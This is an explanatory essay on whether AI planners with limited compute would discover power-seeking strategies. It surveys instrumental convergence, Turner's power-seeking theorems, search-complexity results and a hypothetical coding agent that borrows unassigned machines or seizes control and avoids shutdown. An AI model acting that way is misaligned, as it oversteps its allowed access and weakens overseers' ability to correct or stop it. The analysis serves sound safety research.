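# Would an AI planner with limited compute find power-seeking strategies?

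## What is the argument that limited planners will miss power-seeking strategies?

A planner is any process that generates possible courses of action, predicts their results and picks one. A satellite-navigation program is a planner because it generates routes, estimates the driving time of each and returns one. So is a chess engine, and so is an AI agent that runs on a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), writes out a few approaches to a task, picks one and carries it out by issuing commands to a computer. A planner can do only so much computation on a decision before it has to act, and that amount is its planning compute. We can count it in plans examined or, for a language model, in tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes its reasoning.

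Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns power-seeking strategies, which are plans that gain resources, access or influence beyond what was provided for the task, or that resist correction or shutdown, as a means to some other goal. Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. One reply to the worry accepts that such plans would help but holds that a planner with modest compute will rarely find them.

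### Instrumental convergence and the ideal planner

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals make the same means useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) on the grounds that all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and listed five kinds of useful means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro's post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

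In its exact form the claim concerns an agent that compares every plan. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the idea, writes Π for the set of all policies open to an agent, U for the agent's goal expressed as a score, and E[U | π] for the score the agent expects from policy π. The ideal agent picks

π* = argmax over π in Π of E[U | π],

which is to say the policy with the highest expected score in the whole of Π. Now let X be the policies that share some feature, such as acquiring resources. X is convergent if π* falls inside X for most goals. Arbital sets "most" at 90 percent of a large collection of simply describable goals.

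One reason for this idealization is that it makes prediction possible. According to Arbital, two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose individual quirks may lead them to different moves. Another reason is that it makes proofs possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the claim into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and their toy example shows where they assume an ideal planner. Their universe is divided into regions, each a string of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, while flipping an intact bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, except in one region whose contents don't affect its score. If the other regions start with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that one region, or all but one.

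The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal strategy left two bits in that region unburned while a 0 remained somewhere else. The agent could then burn one of the two, use the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, and score higher, so the strategy was not optimal. A similar swap covers the case where no 0 remains. The proof relies on the agent taking a better strategy whenever one exists. An agent that by definition takes the best of all feasible strategies will do this, but a program that stops after looking at two hundred strategies might miss the better one.

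Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximization is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their model may reveal little about which strategies a particular bounded algorithm will find. They are still confident that a powerful system that only approximates maximization would very probably strip the region of resources too, "if it could figure out how to do so". Bostrom similarly writes that an agent becomes more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons as its intelligence rises, which is why his paper deals mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence. In his report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also makes it a condition that the planner considers power-seeking options at all.

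### The argument in premises

The search-cost argument starts from that "if". It runs as follows:

1. Power-seeking strategies are long. They take many steps, and most of the steps do nothing for the goal until later ones succeed.
2. The cost of finding a plan rises steeply with the length of the plan.
3. The planner has bounded compute.
4. So the planner will probably settle on something else before it reaches a power-seeking strategy.

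In Arbital's notation, the planner examines some subset S of Π and picks the best member of S. If S contains nothing from X, the planner's choice lies outside X, whatever its goal. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the planner having good or modest goals.

The premises can fail separately. The length of power-seeking strategies matters only if they are longer than the ordinary plans they compete with, because a planner that can find a ten-step repair can also search far enough to find a ten-step plan for stealing a password. A plan's length also depends on how it is described. For example, the power-seeking option is a single move in Arbital's description of the world as an enormously complicated game, where a player must first choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more.

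The argument assumes that the compute needed for search rises steeply with the length of a plan. To assess this, we first need to know how fast it rises when the planner has no guidance. It is harder to determine how much learned heuristics, meaning trained guesses about which actions are promising, reduce it. Every physical machine has limited compute, so that fact alone proves little. The important questions are whether more reasoning makes power-seeking more likely and whether limiting planning compute can serve as a safeguard. The conclusion that the planner will settle on something other than power-seeking depends on theorems about non-optimal planners, including results by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, and on what AI agents have found in practice.

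The argument covers only plans that a planner has to work out for itself, and some routes to power-seeking do not depend on such plans. Arbital points out that a program does not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more resources. A planner that already has this knowledge does not need to search for it. Arbital also describes a route that involves hardly any planning, in which the programmers add computing power, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behavior went along with the improvement.

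Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a related objection to Omohundro, that an optimization algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers defined for it. On that view, a chess program chooses among chess moves, and extra computation only improves its chess. This claim is stronger than the search-cost argument because it puts power-seeking strategies outside Π, where no amount of compute could reach them. It is persuasive for a program whose only actions are chess moves, but much weaker for an agent that can type commands into a networked computer, since the commands that borrow another machine are in the same space as the commands that edit a file.

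### Discovery, choice and execution

A power-seeking plan has to pass three stages before it has any effect. Discovery means that the planner generates the plan and examines it. Choice means that the planner prefers it to the alternatives. Execution means that the plan works when the planner tries it. The probability that the planner gains power through such a plan is therefore a product:

P(discovery) × P(choice, given discovery) × P(execution, given choice).

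If any factor is close to zero, so is the product, and an observer who sees only that an agent has never seized anything cannot tell which factor is responsible. The search-cost argument concerns only discovery, which becomes more likely with extra compute because the planner examines more plans. Extra compute doesn't necessarily change whether the planner chooses a plan it has found, because a planner that correctly judges a plan useless will still do so with ten times the compute.

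### Drexler's bounded services

The best-known case for expecting capable AI without power-seeking rests mainly on what people choose to build. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, with no single agent pursuing goals across the whole future. A translation service, for example, takes in text, produces text in another language, and is then finished. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the next page. Such services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars and even military tactics among the services. These systems plan, and Drexler is willing to call many of them agents, but they pursue bounded tasks.

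Drexler argues that pursuing convergent instrumental goals would impede a service of this kind. A system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by securing its existence for the next decade, and the effort would delay the translation. On his reading, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to a wide range of goals, but only those of indefinite scope and duration. The argument applies even if the system finds a complete and workable plan for taking over a data center, because it would still have no reason to prefer that plan.

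Bostrom had already considered a goal that looks bounded, making exactly 32 paperclips, and argued that it might not stay bounded. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check the count again and again, and keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as this had no relevant downside and no other action promised more. Drexler's position is close to this one, because his services are penalized for using time and resources and so fall under Bostrom's exception. The remaining dispute is whether developers will build systems that these penalties constrain.

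Drexler comes closer to addressing whether a planner would find power-seeking strategies in two passages on how developers optimize a system. One says that planning uses resources, so optimizing a system to minimize planning outside its task narrows the scope for perverse plans. The other says that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In both passages, developers who care about efficiency will remove modeling and search that do not serve the task. The argument from limited compute instead supposes a planner that is free to search anywhere but does not get far enough to find power-seeking strategies.

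Drexler's point about choice can fail where the argument that power-seeking strategies take too much compute to find still holds, and vice versa. If a planner has very little compute and an open-ended goal, such as maximizing a company's profits forever, power would help with that goal. Drexler's point then no longer offers protection, but the difficulty of finding such strategies might. If a planner has a warehouse of processors and only one sentence to translate, the argument about compute is weak, but Drexler's point still applies.

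*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler by a reader named Richard, doubts that AI services will keep to bounded tasks. Somebody has to combine the services, and an overseer that allocates them across a large project may need long episodes, broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning. Companies would also have reason to remove slow human managers and might give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value", which Drexler agrees would be dangerous. If that happens, the system would have more reason to choose power-seeking strategies, so the argument that it will miss them would depend more on how much compute it needs to find them.

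Language models challenge the claim that limited planners won't discover power-seeking strategies. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written four years after the original report, Drexler still held that convergent subgoals offer no value to a system with time- and resource-bounded goals. But he added that language models can readily "propose plans for world conquest, depending on how they are prompted". A model that has read a great deal about power can propose a power-seeking plan without a long search. The plan may be only an outline that lacks most of the working steps, and proposing it on request is different from arriving at it while doing some other job. Still, this ability fits poorly with the idea that such plans are out of reach.

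### A coding agent as a worked example

Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent a failing program to repair. At each step the agent has 10 possible actions, among them opening a file, editing a line, running the tests and sending a request to another machine. Three plans are available:

| Plan | Steps | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fix | 6 | The program works |
| Obtaining extra machine time | 3 | Faster tests, on computers the task did not include |
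| Large-scale seizure of control | 1,000 | Lasting command of many systems, and protection from shutdown |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, a real agent has far more than 10 options at most steps, and the same plan could be divided into more or fewer steps. The numbers still show that the second and third plans differ in scale, even though both meet the definition of a "power-seeking strategy".

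The argument about search looks strong against the 1,000-step plan, but its first premise is doubtful for the machine-time plan, which takes half as many steps as the fix. Drexler's point about choice also applies better to the 1,000-step plan, because seizing control of many systems would be an absurd detour for an agent that has to fix a bug by the afternoon. Borrowing a faster machine might be worthwhile. The agent would still have to fix the program afterwards, but if the tests are slow enough, the three extra steps would save more time during the task than they take. Whether the agent borrows the machine then depends on what else its goal and training count against a plan, such as using computers that nobody assigned to it.

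## How does the cost of search grow with the length of a plan?

A planner without learned knowledge has no reason to try one action before another, so it has to search blindly through sequences of actions. If it considers b actions at each step (the branching factor) and looks d steps ahead (the search depth), there are b^d possible sequences, because each step multiplies the count by b. The number of sequences therefore grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

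The coding agent in the worked example has 10 possible actions at each step, so there are 10^3 = 1,000 sequences of three steps, 10^6 = 1,000,000 of six steps and 10^1000 of a thousand steps. If it tries shorter sequences first, it finds the three-step machine-time plan within its first 1,110 sequences and the six-step ordinary fix within its first 1,111,110. It never reaches the thousand-step plan for seizing control, since even a computer that had checked a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would still be on those of 27 steps.

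Faster hardware adds only a few steps to the plans a planner can search. If b actions are available at each step, a planner that can evaluate N sequences can search to a depth of about log N / log b. When b is 10, ten times as much compute adds one step, and a million times as much adds six. When b is 100, a million times as much adds only three.

More than one sequence may work, in which case the search takes fewer than b^d tries. If a hundred of the million six-step sequences repair the program, a blind search should find one after roughly ten thousand tries. But a very long plan would still take too many tries to find. Suppose that half of the available actions at each of the thousand steps would serve equally well. Then 5^1000 sequences lead to control of the systems, but they are only one in 2^1000 of the total, or about one in 10^301.

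### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have proved that, in general, the computation a planner needs grows exponentially with the length of the plan. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents an algorithm for decision problems in which each action leads to a new state, possibly at random, and yields some reward. Classical methods calculate over every state, which is infeasible when there are too many states to list, but this algorithm needs only a simulator. It simulates each of the k available actions C times from the current state, does the same from every state that results, and continues to a depth of H steps. It then works back from the end, averaging over the random outcomes and taking the best action at each point.

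The running time grows as (kC)^H, so it rises exponentially with H, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. It does not depend on the number of states, so a planner can act well in an enormous or even infinite world without examining every state.

No other method can avoid this exponential growth if it can use only a simulator. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues used a tree H steps deep, with two actions at each state, and put a reward at one random leaf and none elsewhere. The planner gets no hint of the right direction until it reaches that leaf, so it needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls.

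H depends on how far into the future the planner cares about results. In these problems, a discount factor γ sets that distance, and a reward n steps away counts γ^n times as much as a reward now. If the planner can ignore rewards that count for less than a hundredth of a reward now, H is about 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 458 steps when γ is 0.99. The number of calls then rises from about 10^13 to about 10^138. Agents that care about the distant future have the most to gain from lasting power, but they would also have to search deepest.

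Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, asked the more basic question of whether any plan reaches the goal. He described the world with a finite list of true-or-false facts. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the planner can take it) and postconditions (facts it changes). Bylander proved that answering this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (as n² or n³, for example, rather than 2^n), and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Theorists usually assume that no algorithm solves all of these in polynomial time, although nobody had proved it when Bylander wrote.

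Tight limits on the actions do little to make planning easier. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Part of the difficulty is that actions can undo earlier work, so even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. If actions can make facts true but never false, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, though finding it can still be hard.

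Some problems are easy even though their plans are long. One of Bylander's examples is a slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants from the bottom up, so it needs hardly any search to find a plan, even for a thousand blocks.

### Typical problems are often easier

A worst-case theorem concerns the hardest problem in a class. The tree with one rewarded leaf is like a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right, so six digits can take up to a million tries. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, six digits would take at most sixty tries, and a thousand digits at most ten thousand. Bylander acknowledged that heuristic methods may solve most instances efficiently. His theorem doesn't show how often real problems give no sign of progress until the whole plan is right.

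A planner can also save computation by merging identical states at the same depth, as Kearns and colleagues point out. Opening file A and then file B leaves the coding agent in the same state as opening B and then A, but b^d counts that state twice. If the planner can reach only a million different states, a thousand-step search with merging involves at most about a billion nodes, whereas b^d would give 10^1000. But in a rich environment, the number of reachable states is itself enormous.

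In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner used a search that discards far more states. It keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. If that fails, the search starts again and also keeps states that make some pair of facts true together for the first time, then triples, and so on. It uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached. Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning benchmarks into 37,921 problems with a single goal fact each and allowed up to two hours per problem. Plain breadth-first search solved 8,762 of them, and the new search solved 34,627, or 91 percent.

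Averaged over the benchmark domains, about 88 percent of the problems could be solved by tracking at most two facts together. With n facts there are only about n² pairs, so the compute this search needs depends on how many facts the planner must track together, and hardly at all on the length of the plan. However, goals that combine several facts are harder, and people designed these benchmarks to be solvable, so these results don't show how often a blind planner would find a route to a data center.

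Results from games are similar. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, started from the same kind of worst case, in which a learner with A actions and T steps may have to try about half of all A^T sequences for an even chance of finding the best one. They then mapped every state of 155 standard test environments, mostly video games, and examined a crude rule that picks whichever action leads to the highest average score if all later actions are random. This rule is optimal in about two-thirds of the environments.

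Where the rule falls short, a planner can try all sequences for the next few steps and judge each by random continuations. Laidlaw and colleagues combine the numbers of steps and continuations into one measure, the effective horizon, and prove that the compute needed grows exponentially only with this measure. In most of the environments, the effective horizon is far shorter than the full game. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the result to environments with random outcomes.

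This bears on the first premise of the search-cost argument, that most steps of a power-seeking strategy do nothing for the goal until later ones succeed. Where the premise holds, almost all random continuations score the same, so the scores can't guide the planner, as with the silent lock. But resources are useful because many different continuations can use them. Once the coding agent has a faster machine, any later sequence that runs the tests finishes sooner, so even an average over random continuations might reveal the gain. The thousand-step plan probably resembles the silent lock for most of its length, unless partial control already helps with the goal.

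### Dividing a budget between breadth and depth

How far ahead a planner with little compute looks depends on how it allocates that compute. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) worked out the best allocation in a model where the tree of possible actions is infinitely wide and deep. Every node has a hidden reward, which is good with probability p and otherwise bad, and a random path earns zero on average. The planner has a fixed number of samples, each revealing the reward at one node, and must place them all before it sees any result. It then follows the path whose revealed rewards have the highest total.

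With 1,000 samples, a planner that looks at 10 actions per node gets to the third level of the tree, while one that looks at two gets to the ninth. Looking at two actions per node is best for most budgets and most values of p. Looking at only one goes deepest but earns nothing, because it leaves no choice between paths. When Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote let the planner change the number of branches partway down, the best policy for a large budget was usually to consider about two first actions and follow each along a single path. With 1,000 samples, that policy reaches 500 steps ahead.

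Searching broadly works better when good rewards are rare and the budget is small, though often only slightly. It also works better when the planner discounts the future heavily. At a discount factor of 0.5, rewards beyond the second level add little value, so searching deeper gains little. Above 0.9, searching two branches is again close to the best choice.

So an agent with modest compute may well consider long plans, but finding one particular long plan is harder. In the model, many paths are good and rewards lie all along each one, which Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge favors depth. Suppose the coding agent keeps 2 of its 10 actions at each step, chosen at random. A given six-step plan survives with probability 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000, and a given thousand-step plan has no realistic chance. A learned heuristic could improve these odds by keeping the right actions.

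### Repeated attempts

A developer can also run the same agent many times. Suppose that one run finds a certain plan with probability p. The run misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one run finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability p that a single run finds the plan is one in a million, a million runs find it with probability 63 percent, and three million with probability 95 percent. When the number of runs N is much smaller than 1/p, the probability of finding it is close to N × p, so doubling the runs nearly doubles the chance.

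If each run is a blind guess, p is 1/b^d, so the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With a million guesses, the coding agent has a 63 percent chance of finding the ordinary fix and about a one in 10^994 chance of finding the thousand-step plan. Repetition matters most for plans of moderate difficulty, which a single run would almost never find but a company with millions of runs should expect to see.

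The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. But copies of one model working on the same task share their training and circumstances, so if one copy has no chance of finding a plan, neither do the others. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give each problem its own hidden success rate and prove that when these rates vary, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

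The difference can be large. Suppose that one task in a thousand contains an opening for a power-seeking plan, and that a run on such a task has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The average rate is then one in a million per run. A million runs on different random tasks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one opening, as before. A million runs on a single random task have only a 0.1 percent chance, because that task most likely has no opening.

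Real models show the same unevenness. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2B, a small language model, a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02 percent of them with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000 attempts each. If every problem had had a 0.02 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86 percent. Models in the Pythia family solved none in 10,000 attempts. These models are very weak by present standards, but the pattern doesn't depend on that. Bay and Yearick show that when difficulty varies smoothly down to nearly impossible problems, the unsolved share shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. Each halving of that share might require four times as many attempts.

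*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that on a coding benchmark, success rises more steeply with the number of attempts for models trained with more compute.

A planner must also recognize a good plan among the bad ones. On a set of math problems, Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when a majority vote or a trained scoring model had to pick the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best. The coding agent can time its tests on a borrowed machine and see at once whether the plan helps, but it has no comparable way to check a plan to seize many systems without trying it.

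### Finds that agents store or share

Runs also stop being independent when agents share what they find, which makes later finds more likely. Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a day, and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a six-step way to get extra machine time. If every run starts from nothing, about one run a day finds the plan, and the plan is lost when that run ends. If the agent writes the plan into shared notes or a code library, every later run can read it. The plan can also end up in the next model's training data. Reading the plan takes six steps, no matter how many sequences agents examined to find it.

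After three days, the chance that at least one run has found the plan is 95 percent. Once the plan is in the store, later agents can retrieve it with almost no search. The chance of finding a plan therefore depends on the total search by all agents that contribute to the store, which can be enormous even if each agent has little compute. A stored plan may no longer work for the next agent, since an administrator may have changed a password or closed off a machine. But if only one of the six steps fails, the agent has about 10 alternatives to try, compared with a million sequences for the whole plan.

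## What do the theorems say about planners that are not optimal?

The compute needed for search limits which plans a planner can find, but not which of those plans it prefers. A separate group of theorems covers preference, and the earliest of them were about optimal planners.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move among a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as the best result the agent can achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose one action gives access to a larger region of states, which contains a relabeled copy of the smaller region that another action gives access to. Whenever a reward function favors the smaller region, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favors the larger region. So, ignoring ties, at least half of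 the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states favor the larger region. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so for most reward functions an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid it. However, in one small environment from the paper's appendix, the more powerful of two moves is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. The proofs require an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal.

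### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property. Take any procedure that picks an outcome, and let θ be the setting that steers it, such as a utility function. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that it picks an outcome from set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the setting always reverses a preference for A:

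if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

If n different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. This follows from counting, because each setting that favors A yields n different settings that favor B, none of which comes from another setting that favors A.

Their illustration comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. So A contains one outcome and B contains two. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and the table shows what three planners do in each case. The first is optimal. The second examines two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. The third uses first-success search, which stops at the first plan it judges good enough, here by checking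 outcomes in random order and accepting any worth at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal choice | Chance of fruit, better of two | Chance of fruit, first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | 44% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 67% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 89% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 89% | 100% |

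The optimal planner stays alive in four of the six cases, and the planner that examines two outcomes probably stays alive in the same four. First-success search favors survival in two cases and favors neither survival nor death in the other four. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves this tendency toward survival for all three, and for any other procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. That includes a planner that seeks the worst outcome. A program that always goes left, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable and has no such tendency.

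A planner that examines two outcomes uses very little compute, but this result doesn't refute the search-cost argument, because the proof lets the planner draw its candidates evenly from the list of outcomes. Real planners have to build candidates out of actions. Turner and Tadepalli point out the difference in a footnote about a planner that chooses at random. It picks a random destination and drives there, rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

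The theorem for small samples leaves out the search needed to find outcomes, because it assumes the planner samples outcomes directly. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible outcomes for the coding agent lie at the end of thousand-step plans. If the agent draws two outcomes, with each equally likely, it will almost certainly see at least one of these 99, but it will almost certainly see none if it draws two random sequences of actions instead.

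### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, does involve finding a strategy. The player collects treasure and avoids traps, and the game is notoriously hard for learning programs because rewards are sparse. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps. Many more screens can appear at step 1,000 if it leaves than if it stays, so a perfect planner that ranks outcomes by the final screen will leave under most ways of assigning values to screens. An exhaustive search could find this planner's policy, but with five actions at each step it would have to cover 5^1000 sequences, or about 10^699.

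Turner and Tadepalli therefore turned to learning programs and a simpler reward, which gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet the agent holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. DQN, a learning program from 2015, explores too poorly to leave that room. Raising the value of swords makes no difference, because a reward that DQN never encounters can't affect what it learns. So changing these values can't retarget DQN away from the first room.

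A program that can explore three more rooms can bring back a sword. It stays if keys are worth more than swords, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Go-Explore, a later program that returns to places it has already reached and explores onward from them, can probably find items across the whole level, which makes it even more retargetable. For an agent that can reach all four kinds of item and picks the best result, at least three times as many arrangements of the values favor leaving as favor staying.

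Turner and Tadepalli concluded from this that, although optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they "cannot learn such complex action sequences *at all*". This comes close to accepting, for those agents, the argument that power-seeking strategies take too much search to find. They did not expect the argument to hold for long, because developers want learning programs that they can direct to many tasks, and such programs are retargetable.

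In this example, the search happens during training. The training process is what's retargetable, and it produces a policy that seeks power. That policy may do hardly any search when it plays and still walk straight out of the first room. Tightly limiting its planning compute when it acts therefore wouldn't rule out a strategy that training had already found.

### When the tendency appears

As some planners run for more steps, their choices converge on those of a procedure that has the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, such a planner will have the tendency too from some finite step T onward. Their example is value iteration, which starts with a guess about the value of every state and repeatedly corrects each guess using the values of neighboring states. It eventually finds an optimal policy, so if the conjecture is right, a long enough run will tend to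 produce power-seeking policies. But the conjecture puts no bound on T, which could be ten rounds or more than any computer could complete.

The paper does give a rate for a much simpler problem, where a program learns by trial which of five single moves is best. It explores with probability ε on each trial and otherwise repeats the best move so far. The chance that it has never tried the best move after T trials is at most (1 − ε/4)^T. If ε is 0.1, it finds the best move within 100 trials with a probability of at least 92 percent. The program would need millions of trials to find the best of the million six-step sequences open to the coding agent, much as a blind search would.

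Turner has also answered a stronger objection, that computational complexity rules out an AI taking over the world. In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner replies that humans are physically possible intelligences and have come close to taking over the world. Nobody would argue, Turner adds, that Hitler could not have conquered North America because planning the supply lines meant solving NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. This is a good reply to anyone who treats worst-case theorems like Bylander's as a barrier to conquest. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a planner with little compute will miss such plans, since a state at war can put thousands of people to work on planning.

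A toy case shows how the tendency can depend on search depth. An agent has to end up in one of ten outcomes. One is a single step away, and the other nine are four steps away, through a hub three steps from the start. Each outcome has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, steps cost nothing, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and counts any reward beyond that as zero.

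A planner that looks two steps ahead sees only one outcome and always takes it. With three steps it also sees the hub, but the hub itself has no reward, so its choice stays the same. With four steps it sees all ten outcomes, nine of which lie beyond the hub. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the planner goes to the hub for 90 percent of reward draws.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem explains the 90 percent figure, because the nearby outcome's reward can be swapped with that of any of the nine outcomes behind the hub. It doesn't give the threshold, which is how far ahead the planner must look to find those nine outcomes. With 10 actions at each step, looking four steps ahead means examining 10,000 sequences. If the hub were thirty steps away, the planner would have to examine 10^31 sequences, but a planner that did so would still go to the hub for 90 percent of reward draws.

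The change is more gradual if the planner examines outcomes one at a time. Once it knows the nearby outcome and m of those behind the hub, it goes to the hub with probability m/(m + 1), which is 50 percent after one and 75 percent after three. The threshold also depends on the planner treating unseen outcomes as worthless. The best of nine such rewards averages 0.9. A planner that had learned to value hubs at 0.9 would go to one in 90 percent of draws as soon as it could see three steps ahead, without examining anything behind the hub.

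### Caring further ahead and searching further ahead

Some experiments appear to measure such an effect directly. Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, with help from Simon Suo, calculated how much power an agent has in each cell of several small mazes, using Turner and colleagues' definition. When the discount factor is low, the agent cares almost entirely about rewards it can reach immediately. Every junction then gives it about the same power, corridors give it less, and dead ends give it the least.

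Harris then raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, and power became concentrated in fewer and fewer cells near the center of the maze. One outer junction is at least 10 steps from the far corner, while a central junction is no more than 7 steps from any cell. That difference matters only to an agent that cares about rewards several steps away. The same pattern appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells. Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for the few most powerful positions, but each experiment had only one agent.

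These experiments varied the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the agent cares about results, but not the search depth. Harris used value iteration to compute optimal policies throughout, so even the most short-sighted agent's policy came from a complete search.

The hub example separates the effect of discounting from the effect of limited lookahead. Rewards behind the hub arrive three steps later than the nearby one, so a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 values them an eighth as much. Even if it sees all ten outcomes, it goes to the hub in only 11 percent of reward draws. At a discount factor of 0.99, it goes there in 87 percent. A planner that sees only two steps ahead never goes there, even at 0.99. Harris's maps therefore show which positions are valuable to a far-sighted agent, but not how much compute an agent needs to discover that.

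### Power for a bounded agent

The usual definition of power also assumes complete search. Turner and colleagues write it as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is a state, γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in that state, and V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Using V* is a problem for limited agents, because they may not know how to get the best possible result. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

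An alternative definition of power uses a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows about. The definition replaces the optimal value, V*, with the value of that policy, so it measures the agent's power relative to its own abilities.

They illustrate this with a world that offers 10^(10^10) actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find both states on the left but will almost certainly find only one of the three on the right.

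Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Going left is worth 2/3 to either kind of agent, because the better of two rewards averages 2/3. Going right is worth 3/4 to an ideal planner, which can choose among three states, but only 1/2 to the agent that knows of only one of them. So the ideal planner gains power by going right, and the limited agent by going left.

A limited planner can therefore still seek power, but only power it knows how to use. For the coding agent, extra machine time might count, while the thousand-step seizure of control would not. An agent also gains power in this sense whenever it improves pol, such as by learning more about its environment. The definition doesn't establish that limited agents tend to move toward states where they have more of this power. They would still have to find the moves that lead there and prefer them.

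### Do the theorems predict what an agent will do?

Several philosophers doubt that we can learn much about behavior by counting goals, even for a planner that finds every option. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail.

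Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with random desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would suggest. The agent is biased toward leaving less to luck, keeping its current desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement.

Gallow adds that more options take more effort to think through. This matters for planners with little compute because the theorems assume that deliberation takes no effort. In the hub example, the nine extra outcomes help only if the improvement they bring outweighs the effort of examining them.
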